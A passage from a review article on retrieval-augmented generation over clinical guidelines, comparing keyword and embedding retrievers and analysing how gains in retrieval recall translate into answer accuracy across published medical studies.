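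The query format also changed the ranking. When the queries were copied sentences instead of keywords, BM25 rose from 0.694 to 0.883 on transcriptions, close to Nomic's 0.889. On case reports it reached 0.999, as expected when the query is the document's own first sentence. BioLORD, a medical retriever, rose from 0.225 to 0.884 on the same reports. MedCPT gained much less on those reports and did slightly worse with sentences on the invented notes, probably because it was trained on short PubMed searches.

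Chunking may still matter in guidelines despite the 0.2% figure. Splitting by section left all 500 transcriptions whole and divided only one case report, so two of the four methods were practically the same on those documents. Mikkelsen also counted a search as successful if it returned any chunk of the right document, but in a guideline, the wrong chunk of the right document can recommend the wrong drug. Document length affected some models. OpenAI's small model, for example, scored 0.515 on the shortest third of the case reports and 0.282 on the longest third.

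Mikkelsen recognised that the queries shared too many words with the documents and tested new queries on 100 documents of each type. GPT-4o extracted details such as the specialty, diagnoses and patient's age from each document, then wrote the new queries from those details alone. On case reports, BM25's score with natural-language queries fell only from 0.999 to 0.980. Mikkelsen concludes that BM25 is strong on case reports and that its lead is only partly a result of the test's design.

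That conclusion is reasonable for case reports, but the check does not remove the problem, because the diagnosis still came from the document. The name of a rare disease makes the right document easy for BM25 to find, and a patient or a junior doctor might not know that name. On the invented notes, BM25's score with keyword queries rose from 0.266 to 0.856 because the old keywords included many standard phrases and the new ones were cleaner. The check changed the quality of the queries as well as their overlap with the text, so it can't isolate the effect of overlap.

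### How a known-item test favours word matching

NICE's guideline on jaundice in newborns lists four factors that make "significant hyperbilirubinaemia" (serious jaundice) more likely, including a previous sibling whose jaundice needed phototherapy (light treatment). Lewis and colleagues used 70 questions to test answers, including "What factors identify babies as being at increased risk of developing significant hyperbilirubinaemia?" A parent might instead ask, "My daughter went yellow after birth and needed light treatment. Will the new baby get it too?"

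Both questions need the same recommendation. Suppose "hyperbilirubinaemia" occurs in 20 of the 10,195 NICE chunks and "baby" or "babies" in 800. The BM25 formula then gives the first word a weight of 6.2 and the second a weight of 2.5. The question that uses the guideline's wording contains both, so the right chunk will rank near the top. The parent's question shares only "baby" with the recommendation, so the right chunk scores about the same as hundreds of others. A chunk about light exercise for new mothers could easily rank above it. An embedding model has a better chance of finding the right chunk, because it can associate a yellow baby with jaundice and light treatment with phototherapy.

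People who write questions for a known-item test work from the passage and so tend to reuse its wording, which suits BM25. Shared wording also helps embeddings, since nearly all of Mikkelsen's models did better when the query shared more words with the document. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore treat all their scores as upper limits on what real users would get.

However, real questions do not always favour embeddings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's users wrote long questions, averaging about 176 characters, and roughly a quarter were looking up an exact identifier, such as a decision number. On these questions, their system's lead over BM25 was about 0.04, half of what they measured on generated questions. They describe this as an internal observation and don't report how many questions it covers. Their system was also trained on generated questions, which may have given it an advantage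 on those. Doctors who search for a drug by name might resemble these users, but patients who describe symptoms probably would not.

A known-item test also counts an equally good passage as a miss. Suppose a language model writes a question from the sentence on metformin that NICE repeats under three headings, and the question does not mention the patient's other conditions. Nothing in the question shows which copy it came from. A retriever that returns all three copies at the top in random order will average a recall@1 of 33% and an MRR of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61, although all three copies answer the question.

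Overlapping chunks cause the same error. Lee and colleagues repeated 200 characters of each diabetes chunk at the start of the next, so an answer in the repeated part appeared in two chunks, but only one counted as correct. The error probably lowers scores for embeddings more than for BM25. If two passages give the same advice in different words, BM25 gives a higher rank to the one whose words were copied into the question, which is the one counted as correct.

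### What a fair comparison needs

The people who write the questions should not have the guideline in front of them. A hospital could collect questions that doctors and patients have already asked, or give clinicians short case descriptions and have them type what they would search for. Either way, it should keep the spelling mistakes, abbreviations and vague wording. The 85 expert questions from the German study are public, so another team could run BM25 on them with fairly little work, although someone would first have to mark the chunks that answer each question.

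Each question also needs a list of every passage that would answer it. The medical questions that Lee, Jang and colleagues took from the BioASQ collection have about 33 acceptable passages each. For a guideline, a practical method is to pool the first ten results from every retriever, remove duplicates and have clinicians mark the passages that contain the answer, without telling them which retriever found each one. This takes far more work than a known-item test. Five retrievers and 300 questions would produce up to 15,000 passages to check, though many would be duplicates.

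*MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark of medical embeddings, uses two other methods. One gives partial credit, such as 1 for a passage on the same diagnosis, 0.5 for a different diagnosis in the same category and 0 for an unrelated one. That would be risky for guidelines, where a passage on a similar diagnosis may name a drug the patient can't take. In the other method, which suits guidelines better, an evaluator compared the first three results from two models for each of 530 queries. The results appeared side by side, in random order and without the models' names, and the evaluator chose the better list or called a tie.

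A test should use the documents the system will search, split into the same chunks. Results from other collections can be badly misleading. Voyage-3.5 had the second-highest recall of the single retrievers on NICE, but on the patents in *FormBench* its nDCG@10 was 0.0025, compared with 0.3751 for BM25. For a hospital in Germany, even a careful test on NICE would not show how the same models handle German compound words and the layout of AWMF guidelines.

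A few dozen questions are too few to tell good retrievers apart. Even the 384 questions in the German study did not separate BM25 from OpenAI's large model. A hospital that finds two retrievers this close on its own questions can reasonably choose the one that is cheaper or easier to run on its own computers.

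## How much a better retriever changes the answer

A retriever that finds the right chunk more often mainly helps with questions where it finds a chunk the old retriever missed. The language model may already have been answering some of those questions correctly without the chunk, so a large gain in recall can produce only a small gain in accuracy.

### The relation between recall and accuracy

Let r be the retriever's recall at the number of chunks the model receives. Let a(hit) be the share of questions the model answers correctly when the right chunk is in its prompt, and a(miss) the share it answers correctly when the chunk is absent. Then:

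accuracy = r × a(hit) + (1 − r) × a(miss)

If a new retriever changes recall by Δr and the other two values stay the same, accuracy changes by:

Δr × (a(hit) − a(miss))

On the NICE guidelines, Lewis and colleagues measured a recall@5 of 0.806 for BM25 and 0.962 for Voyage-3-Large, so Δr is 0.156. They did not measure a(hit) or a(miss), so the accuracies below are only illustrative.

| Accuracy on a hit | Accuracy on a miss | Gain from the better retriever |
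|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 0.156 × 0.10 = 1.6 points |
| 95% | 60% | 0.156 × 0.35 = 5.5 points |
| 95% | 0% | 0.156 × 0.95 = 14.8 points |

The first row describes a model that retained most of the guideline from training, and the second a model that retained less of it. The third describes a system whose prompt restricts the model to the retrieved text, so it declines to answer whenever the retriever misses the relevant passage. A refusal counts as a failure here, although it is safer than a wrong answer.

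Newer models have more medical knowledge from training, which raises a(miss), the accuracy when the retriever misses the relevant passage. The same gain in recall therefore improves overall accuracy less. Recent guideline changes, such as NICE's new first treatment for type 2 diabetes, are an exception because a model trained before a change could not have learned it.

A better retriever improves answers less when the model receives more chunks, because the gap in recall shrinks. Voyage-3-Large led BM25 in recall by 23.6 points with one chunk, 15.6 with five and 6.9 with fifteen. If the model is 95% accurate with the relevant passage and 60% accurate without it, those leads raise answer accuracy by 8.3, 5.5 and 2.4 points. In the small anaesthesiology test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best retriever similarly led to more correct answers when the model received one passage, but not when it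 received four.

*When Cases Get Rare* provides data for checking the formula. GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the benchmark's questions correctly without retrieval and 89.8% when given the correct case report. Recall@1 was 56.0% for BM25 and 64.3% for BGE-large. If the model does as well after a miss as it does without retrieval, the formula predicts 74.9% accuracy with BM25 and 77.7% with BGE-large. With one retrieved report, the model actually scored between 74.8% and 77.0%, depending on the retriever. Raising recall by about eight points therefore raised accuracy by only two or three. The effect could be even smaller for guidelines, since models are more likely to have learned widely published recommendations than rare cases.

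There is less evidence from guideline text. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) used 59 questions on 11 guidelines from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention. The best system retrieved the answer for 34 questions (57.6%), but the model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered about 42 (71%) correctly. It must have correctly answered at least 8 of the 25 questions for which retrieval missed the answer, so a(miss) was at least 32%. The same model scored 35% without guideline text.

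Both counts are approximate because software decided whether a chunk contained the answer and accepted any response close enough in meaning to the reference. Sivakumar and colleagues also classed 33.9% of responses as "lucky guesses", but they used that label when an LLM judge found that the response followed the retrieved text, without checking whether the response was correct. That figure therefore can't be used to calculate a(miss).

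### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a(hit) and a(miss) stay the same when the retriever changes, but they may not, because different retrievers return different wrong chunks when they miss the right one. A chunk about an unrelated disease may do little harm, while one about the same drug in different patients could lead the model to give the wrong advice. Irrelevant text can also lead to a wrong answer even when the right chunk is retrieved. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, adding 20 unrelated documents to BM25's results cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 66% to 26%.

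Retrieved documents can also differ in usefulness even when they all contain enough information to answer the question. The same study selected 100 research questions for which, according to an LLM judge, all four retrievers had found enough information. Llama 3.1 70B answered 66% correctly with BM25's documents and 54% with MedCPT's. Qwen2.5-72B scored 35% with BM25's and 36% with MedCPT's, slightly below its 38% without retrieval, so finding the right text more often would not have helped it.

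The order of the retrieved passages can affect accuracy even when the passages stay the same. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which did not use medical text, compared answers before and after a reranker reordered the same passages. Accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in two, though each comparison had only eight questions. A reranker may therefore improve answers more than its effect on recall suggests.

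*Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation* shows how far recall and accuracy can diverge. The researchers searched 2.4 million PubMed papers and used GPT-3.5 to answer biomedical questions.

| Retriever | Recall | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, then MedCPT's reranker | 0.567 | 0.86 |
| MedCPT with its reranker | 0.273 | 0.83 |
| BM25 | 0.537 | 0.72 |
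| BioBERT | 0.07 | 0.63 |

BM25 had about twice MedCPT's recall, but accuracy was 11 points lower with BM25. This is partly because recall is defined differently here, as the share of papers on an expert list that the system found. A system can answer a question from one good paper and still have low recall, or use a good paper that the experts did not list.

The filtering was probably more important. Both systems with a reranker discarded papers that it scored as irrelevant, whereas BM25 alone passed its top results straight to the model. Adding the reranker to BM25 raised recall by only 3 points but accuracy by 14. The comparison between BM25 and MedCPT therefore also compares unfiltered with filtered results. The study does not give the number of questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

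### MedRAG and the choice of collection

The best-known study comparing retrievers by the accuracy of the final answers is *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024). It introduced MIRAGE, a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions, and MedRAG, a toolkit for answering them. The questions come from three collections of medical exam questions and two of research questions. The researchers tested 41 combinations of language model, retriever and document collection. They left the answer options out of the retrieval query because a doctor with a real question would not have any.

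The study reports gains of up to 18%, a figure that later papers often repeat. The 18% is the relative increase in GPT-3.5's average accuracy, which rose from 60.69% to 71.57%, or 10.9 percentage points. GPT-4 gained 6.5 points, and PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, gained 0.5.

To compare retrievers, the researchers kept GPT-3.5 as the model and gave it 32 passages per question. Contriever is a general-purpose dense retriever, and SPECTER is a dense model trained on scientific papers. One fusion merged BM25 with MedCPT, and the other merged all four retrievers. These are GPT-3.5's average accuracies, in percent:

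| Collection | BM25 | Contriever | SPECTER | MedCPT | Fusion of two | Fusion of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 69.23 | 68.20 | 64.41 | 69.38 | 70.26 | 69.71 |
| StatPearls (clinical reference articles) | 56.03 | 56.44 | 54.45 | 56.03 | 56.82 | 56.61 |
| Medical textbooks | 57.10 | 56.52 | 54.92 | 57.22 | 57.55 | 57.69 |
| Wikipedia | 57.74 | 58.08 | 55.51 | 58.95 | 60.14 | 59.14 |
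| All four collections | 70.05 | 68.61 | 64.63 | 70.06 | 70.61 | 71.57 |

The collection mattered far more than the retriever. Moving from StatPearls to PubMed added about 13 points with either BM25 or MedCPT, while the two never differed by more than 1.3 points on the same collection. SPECTER scored lowest throughout, probably because it was trained to compare papers with each other rather than questions with passages.

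Retrieval helped most on the research questions. With the best setup, GPT-3.5 gained 31 points on PubMedQA and 16 on BioASQ, but only 1.6 to 2.8 on each of the exam sets. PubMed contains the answers to the research questions, and GPT-3.5 could not answer many of them without retrieval, so finding the right text improved its accuracy a lot.

The retrievers also differed most on those questions. When searching PubMed, SPECTER trailed MedCPT by 11.6 points on PubMedQA but by only 1.8 on MedMCQA, one of the exam sets. A better retriever helped most when the collection contained the answer and the model did not already know it.

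In the MedRAG experiments, GPT-3.5 was also more accurate when the right passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. The models tested are now old, and current ones can answer many more of the exam questions without retrieval, so the size of the gains is out of date. The choice of collection should still matter.

### Later comparisons

*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) assembled 14,816 test items from 13 datasets in English and Chinese, with Wikipedia and PubMed as the main sources. It compared retrievers on three of the datasets, again with GPT-3.5 as the model. MedQA contains exam questions, and DRKG contains questions about how a drug and a disease are related. The fusion retriever combined BGE-base with MedCPT.

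| Retriever | PubMedQA | MedQA | DRKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 68.9% | 67.5% | 35.1% |
| BGE-base | 68.7% | 67.3% | 35.4% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 68.6% | 67.4% | 35.3% |
| MedCPT | 67.9% | 65.8% | 34.4% |
| BM25 | 61.3% | 62.1% | 31.2% |

The dense retrievers scored within two points of one another, although E5-Mistral is many times larger than BGE-base. BM25 scored 3 to 7 points lower. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 61.5% without retrieval. Adding BM25 barely changed that score, while adding BGE-base raised it by nearly 6 points.

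This conflicts with the MedRAG result, where BM25 and MedCPT were about equal. One possible reason is that MedRAG gave the model 32 passages and MRAG gave it 8, and a weaker retriever is more likely to include the right passage among 32 than among 8. The collections and prompts also differed, so this is only a guess.

The same two researchers found an even larger gap in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026). They built a system around Llama 2 13B, a language model from 2023, and replaced one part at a time. Its average score on three tasks was 37.8 without retrieval, 40.9 with BM25, 46.6 with BGE-base and 47.5 with a hybrid of BM25 and BGE-base. Replacing BGE-base with MedCPT in the hybrid lowered the average to 45.6, although it raised the PubMedQA score slightly.

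The search text also affected the results. The system had the language model draft an answer, then searched with the question and the draft together. Searching with the question alone lowered the average from 47.5 to 43.5, a larger drop than replacing BGE-base with MedCPT caused. The tasks included general-knowledge questions and finding names in text, so the averages do not measure medical accuracy.

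*When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, from June 2026, found much smaller differences. It tested five language models with four retrievers on ten sets of questions. The collections were PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a set of patients' questions with doctors' replies. Besides BM25, MedCPT and a hybrid of the two, the researchers tried TF-IDF, an older keyword method that does not correct for repetition in the way BM25 does. These are the average accuracies on three sets of exam questions, in percent:

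| Language model | BM25 | TF-IDF | MedCPT | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.64 | 84.06 | 83.01 | 81.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.33 | 83.13 | 83.28 | 83.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.39 | 79.35 | 79.64 | 79.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.68 | 78.46 | 78.32 | 78.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.61 | 69.17 | 69.47 | 69.46 |

For four of the five models, the best and worst retrievers were less than one point apart. The study describes differences of one or two points for any pairing of model and collection, but a few were larger. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 85.8% with TF-IDF and 81.3% with MedCPT when searching Yahoo Answers. The choice of language model mattered much more, with about 14 points between Mistral-7B and the two largest models.

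These differences may be small because the retrievers found the right text about equally often, which would make Δr small, or because the models gained little from that text. The study doesn't report recall for the exam questions, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Yahoo Answers probably contains few answers to medical exam questions, which would limit what any retriever could find.

### Tests with little or no difference

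*MedDiscover* compared MedCPT with OpenAI's Ada on 100 papers about metabolic disorders, with GPT-4o writing the answers. On questions generated by a language model, answer correctness averaged 0.980 with MedCPT and 0.968 with Ada (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence for MedCPT because each retriever had its own set of 300 questions, and because the reference answers were identical to the responses being tested, which would be expected to produce nearly perfect scores. On 20 questions written by experts, most differences between the systems were not statistically significant.

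The aged-care study, *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, tested how accurately Llama-3.1-8B identified signs of frailty, malnutrition risk and agitation in nursing notes. Accuracy ranged from 88.2% with GTE-large to 94.0% with MedCPT, but the differences among the six embedding models were not significant. BioBERT, which does badly in most retrieval tests, reached 92.7%. The retrieved text consisted of definitions and annotated examples, so a roughly similar example may have been enough for the model to answer correctly.

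Other settings had a larger effect. Increasing the number of retrieved items from one to five improved accuracy by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and retrieving more than five brought no significant further gain. Switching from one common software library to another reduced accuracy by as much as 47%. A team that compares embedding models but leaves these settings at their defaults could miss a larger source of error.

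In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) changed only the search method, keeping the embedding model and language model fixed. They used 250 BioASQ questions and gave GPT-4o-mini ten passages for each. The methods included multi-query search, which rewords the question three times and merges the results, and diversity search (maximal marginal relevance), which avoids passages similar to those it has already chosen.

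| Search method | Share of passages that were relevant | Coverage of the needed information | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Hybrid with BM25 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Dense, then reranker | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Multi-query | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Diversity | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |

The search methods differed by up to 18 points in the share of relevant passages and 11 in coverage, but by only 4 in answer relevancy and 1 in faithfulness. None of these scores measures correctness. Answer relevancy measures whether a response addresses the question, so a response with the wrong dose could still score well. GPT-4o-mini also scored its own answers, a weakness Bal and Puhan acknowledge.

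They also report that answer relevancy fell to 0.287 without retrieved passages, and they take this as proof that retrieval matters. The prompt probably explains much of the fall. It restricted the model to the documents provided and required it to reply that the evidence was insufficient if they did not contain the answer. With no documents, a model that follows the prompt will refuse, even if it could otherwise answer correctly.

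Several of these tests were also too small to detect the gains the formula predicts. A gain of 1.6 points is 4 answers out of 250, and even 5.5 points is only about 14. A result that is not statistically significant therefore doesn't show that the retrievers are equally good.

### How few of these studies used guidelines

The comparisons from MedRAG onwards searched research papers, textbooks, encyclopedias, patient forums and nursing notes, but none searched clinical guidelines. Of the sources used, StatPearls is the closest to a guideline because doctors consult it for clinical decisions, but its articles are not graded recommendations.

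*Pocket RAG* (2026) compared embedding models by the accuracy of the final answers in a system that gives first-aid guidance on a phone without an internet connection. A small general-purpose model, gte-small, did best with all three language models. The choice of language model still made a large difference. With retrieval, Llama3 1B's accuracy rose from 31% to 62.5%, while the other two models reached 90%.

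The studies that used full clinical guidelines did not compare answers from different retrievers. Lewis and colleagues and Vach and colleagues each measured the recall of several retrievers but produced answers with only one retrieval method. Sivakumar and colleagues did the same on the US prevention guidelines, where recall with three retrieved chunks was 0.58 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 0.41 for BM25 and 0.31 for MedCPT.

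Error reviews give some idea of how much a better retriever could help. Vach and colleagues traced 80% of wrong answers to retrieval, which suggests that their models seldom answered correctly when retrieval failed. The share was lower in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), where a system answered exam questions from images of pages. About 56% of its errors came from failing to find a relevant page or discarding one, and 30% came from misreading a page it had found. A better retriever would not fix all of that 56%, because the model could also misread some of the newly found pages.

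A hospital could measure the effect directly by running two retrievers on the same questions and having clinicians grade both sets of answers without knowing which retriever was used. To save time, the clinicians could grade the answers to every question for which only one retriever found the right chunk, and to a random sample of the rest. With BM25 and Voyage-3-Large on the NICE guidelines, only one retriever would find the right chunk for at least 47 of every 300 questions. The random sample is needed because the other chunks in the prompt can change an answer even when both retrievers find the right chunk.

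## The case that retrieval makes clinical answers more accurate

Supporters of retrieval argue that a language model doesn't store a reliable copy of each text it was trained on. Those texts may include a guideline, its earlier versions, another body's guideline on the same disease and thousands of web pages that paraphrase them. To answer the question about an eGFR of 25 from memory, the model has to reproduce one body's current rule, with the right threshold and the right verb. If the guideline text is in the prompt, the model only has to read the rule correctly. He et al. add that retrieved text gives doctors a source to check.

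Retrieval also makes updating simpler, because when a guideline changes, the operator can replace the old chunks without changing the model. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* (2025) makes this argument for a system that advises on a blood test for prostate cancer. The system followed the guidelines better than junior doctors did, but that comparison doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from retrieval.

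There is good evidence that recent models recalled guidelines poorly. *Assessing the Accuracy of Large Language Models on European Guidelines* (2025) put questions about cervical cancer to three models without giving them the guideline text. Raters judged 42% of ChatGPT 4.0's answers completely accurate and satisfactory, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.0 and 28% for DeepSeek R1. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, though the study did not test whether supplying the guideline would have improved the answers.

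### The pooled estimate

*Improving large language model applications in biomedicine with retrieval-augmented generation* (Liu, McCoy and Wright, 2025) combined the results of 20 studies that compared language models with and without retrieval on biomedical tasks. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 in favor of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53.

The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of incorrect ones. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives about 2.03, and converting back to a percentage gives 2.03 / 3.03, or 67%. The same odds ratio adds fewer points when the model is already accurate:

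| Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 44–50% |
| 60% | 67% | 64–70% |
| 80% | 84% | 83–86% |
| 90% | 92% | 91–93% |

The average gain is modest. The 1.35 does not mean 35% more correct answers, which would take the model from 60% to 81%. The gain still matters for a model that starts at 90%, because an extra 2.4 points would remove about a quarter of its errors.

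The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and an individual system's result can fall far outside it. One of the pooled studies tested Almanac, which gave a language model access to medical guidelines and treatment recommendations. According to *Integrating Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models in Nephrology*, Almanac outperformed ChatGPT by an average of 18% on 130 clinical scenarios, and in cardiology it scored 91% to ChatGPT's 69%. The cardiology scores correspond to an odds ratio of about 4.5. The pooled studies covered different tasks and sources of text, so their average is a poor predictor of how any one guideline system will perform.

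Publication bias may make the pooled average too high. Teams have less reason to write up a system that brings no improvement, and small studies are especially prone to this bias because only a large effect reaches statistical significance in them. In a cardiology study with 449 questions, described below, GPT-4o's improvement had an odds ratio of 1.3, about the same as the pooled figure, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A study with 20 questions would almost certainly miss an effect of that size, so the small studies that report significant gains will tend to be those that measured very large effects, some of them partly due to luck.

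### Hepatitis C: text, tables and instructions

*Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest reported gains, a rise in GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 43.0% to 99.0%. The study used the 2020 European guideline on hepatitis C. Two liver specialists wrote 20 questions: ten on the guideline's main text, five on its tables and five about patients. The model answered each question five times in every setup, and the same specialists graded the answers without knowing which setup had produced them. An answer counted as accurate only if everything in it was right.

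The team changed the setup in steps, so the table shows how accuracy rose along the way:

| What the model received | All questions | Main text | Tables | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Plus the guideline as extracted from the PDF | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Plus cleaned text, with tables as data files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Plus consistent headings, with tables as lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
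| Plus instructions on how to read the guideline | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The guideline text itself accounted for 24 of the 56 points gained. Cleaning and restructuring it added 23, and the instructions added the last 9. These shares might have differed if the team had made the changes in another order. Adding 54 example questions with answers brought no further improvement.

Much of the benefit of restructuring came on questions about tables. Giving the model the raw text raised accuracy on these questions by 16 points, which was not significant. Turning the tables into lists and making the headings consistent raised it by another 36 points. When the model read the tables as images, it extracted the relevant information correctly only 16% of the time. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from November 2023, so a current one may need less of this preparation.

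The hepatitis team put the guideline in the prompt without cutting it into chunks, so the study did not test a retriever, despite its title. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (2026) distinguishes this kind of design from formal retrieval. The hepatitis result is closer to what a system could achieve if its retriever never missed the right passage.

The 43% starting point may reflect more than poor recall. The model's training ran to April 2023, well after the guideline came out, so outdated information can't explain all its errors. This supports the claim that models recall guidelines badly. But when given only the question, the model wasn't told to follow the European guideline, and the specialists graded every answer against that guideline. North American liver societies publish their own hepatitis C guidelines, so an answer that followed those could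 have been marked wrong. That is a real failure for a European hospital, though telling the model which guideline to use might have fixed part of it.

The study's p-values probably overstate its certainty because they assume 100 independent answers per setup, when each setup answered 20 questions five times. If the five answers to a question always agreed, the 95% confidence interval for the starting accuracy would be about 24% to 64% instead of 34% to 53%. The rise from 43% to 99% is too large to be explained by chance under either assumption, but the 11-point gain from the first round of cleaning amounts to only about two of the 20 questions.

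### Oncology: correct statements, not correct questions

In *GPT-4 for Information Retrieval and Comparison of Medical Oncology Guidelines*, Ferber and colleagues (2024) used a retrieval system to search guidelines from the American and European oncology societies. GPT-4 answered questions about pancreatic cancer, metastatic colorectal cancer and liver cancer, and the team compared each statement in the answers with the original documents.

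| | Statements | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 163 | 93 (57%) | 29 | 41 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 218 | 184 (84%) | 24 | 10 |

With retrieval, answers were longer and contained almost twice as many correct statements and a quarter as many wrong ones. The improvement corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4. The percentages count statements, so an answer with many correct details could raise the score even if it omitted the most important recommendation.

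Kather, who leads the laboratory that ran the study, said in *GPT-4 API to answer medical oncology questions based on guidelines* that these data "debunk" claims that language models are unsuited to oncology. The results do show that a poor score without guideline text was no reason to dismiss GPT-4 for this work. But the test measured agreement with documents, so it doesn't show whether the system would help oncologists treat patients.

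### Cardiology: 14 models on the same exam questions

The hepatitis and oncology studies each tested one model, and both models are now old. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, six of them with downloadable weights. They used 449 multiple-choice questions from the American College of Cardiology's self-assessment programme, which doctors use to prepare for their specialist exam. Human users average about 78%.

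The collection held 123 documents: 109 American and European guidelines and consensus statements from 2012 to 2024, and 14 textbooks. The system cut them into chunks of up to 500 tokens with a 20% overlap. Each language model reworded the exam question as a search query, and the retriever returned up to 15 chunks.

All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, nine of them significantly. These are the results for seven, with odds ratios worked out from the percentages:

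| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 1.1 | No |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 1.3 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 1.3 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Cohere Command | 32.3% | 50.6% | 18.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
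| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 4.1 | Yes |

This is the best evidence for retrieval among the guideline studies described here. It has far more questions than the hepatitis study, and they weren't written from the indexed chunks. The questions are behind a paywall, and a web search for the first ten words of each found no sign that they had leaked into public text. The gains also appear across several model families, so they aren't specific to one.

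The results for downloadable models are encouraging for hospitals that want to keep patients' details on their own computers. DeepSeek R1 had the highest score both with and without retrieval. Mistral Large 2 with retrieval came within three points of GPT-4o without it. OpenEvidence, a commercial platform built for clinicians, scored 81.3%, about the same as GPT-4o alone.

The largest gain, 32.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, is harder to attribute to the guidelines. Without retrieval, the model tended to choose answer A whatever the question and scored 24.9%, about what guessing among four options would give. With retrieval, it no longer defaulted to A. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model basing its answers on the questions, perhaps because the prompt had changed, rather than from finding the right recommendation.

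The collection could also have lowered the stronger models' accuracy. It mixed guidelines published on two continents over 12 years, so a search might return advice that a later document had replaced. Tarabanis and colleagues did not grade the retrieved chunks separately, so their results can't show how often this happened.

### Rheumatology: can a small model overtake a large one?

If retrieval supplies the knowledge, a hospital might need only a small model that can use the retrieved text well. Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues tested this idea in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* (2026), using ten anonymised cases from a German rheumatology centre. Five models suggested diagnoses and treatments, with and without passages from European, American and Scottish guidelines. The system retrieved three passages, totalling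 no more than about 1,000 words.

The main measure was the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of a model's suggestions that were right, with recall, the share of the right suggestions that the model made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs four treatments and the model suggests five, of which three are right. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67.

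Mixtral 8×7B with retrieval scored highest, with 72% for diagnosis and 73% for treatment. It beat the two large models in the test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the next-best scores came from models given no guideline text, Nemotron 70B for diagnosis (71%) and Qwen-Turbo for treatment (72%). Felde and colleagues class all three as small models, which they define as having fewer than 100 billion parameters.

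A lead of one point means very little with ten cases. Five models under four conditions make 20 combinations, and the best of 20 will often look good partly by chance. Felde and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals. Comparing Mixtral with retrieval to Nemotron without it also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the models differ in many other ways. They do report, however, that retrieval generally improved accuracy, most consistently for small models.

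Two senior rheumatologists judged 9% of the responses unsuitable for clinical use. Some responses recommended treatments because they wrongly assumed the patient had already received other drugs. Guideline text doesn't correct a mistake about the patient's history, so a small model that uses guidelines well could still be unsafe.

### What else changed besides the text

A team that adds retrieval usually rewrites the prompt as well. The new prompt may tell the model to follow a particular guideline, consider each condition, or answer in a set format, and any of these instructions could improve accuracy without retrieval.

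*Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* tested the prompt separately from the guideline text. GPT-4's answers fully agreed with the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines on 5 of 12 questions. With a purpose-written prompt they agreed on 11, and with the same prompt plus the guideline as a PDF they agreed on 10. The prompt alone accounts for the whole improvement, and the difference between 11 and 10 is negligible. The PDF may still have helped keep recommendations within the guideline. GPT-4o without it recommended treatments outside the guideline five times, and the version with it never did.

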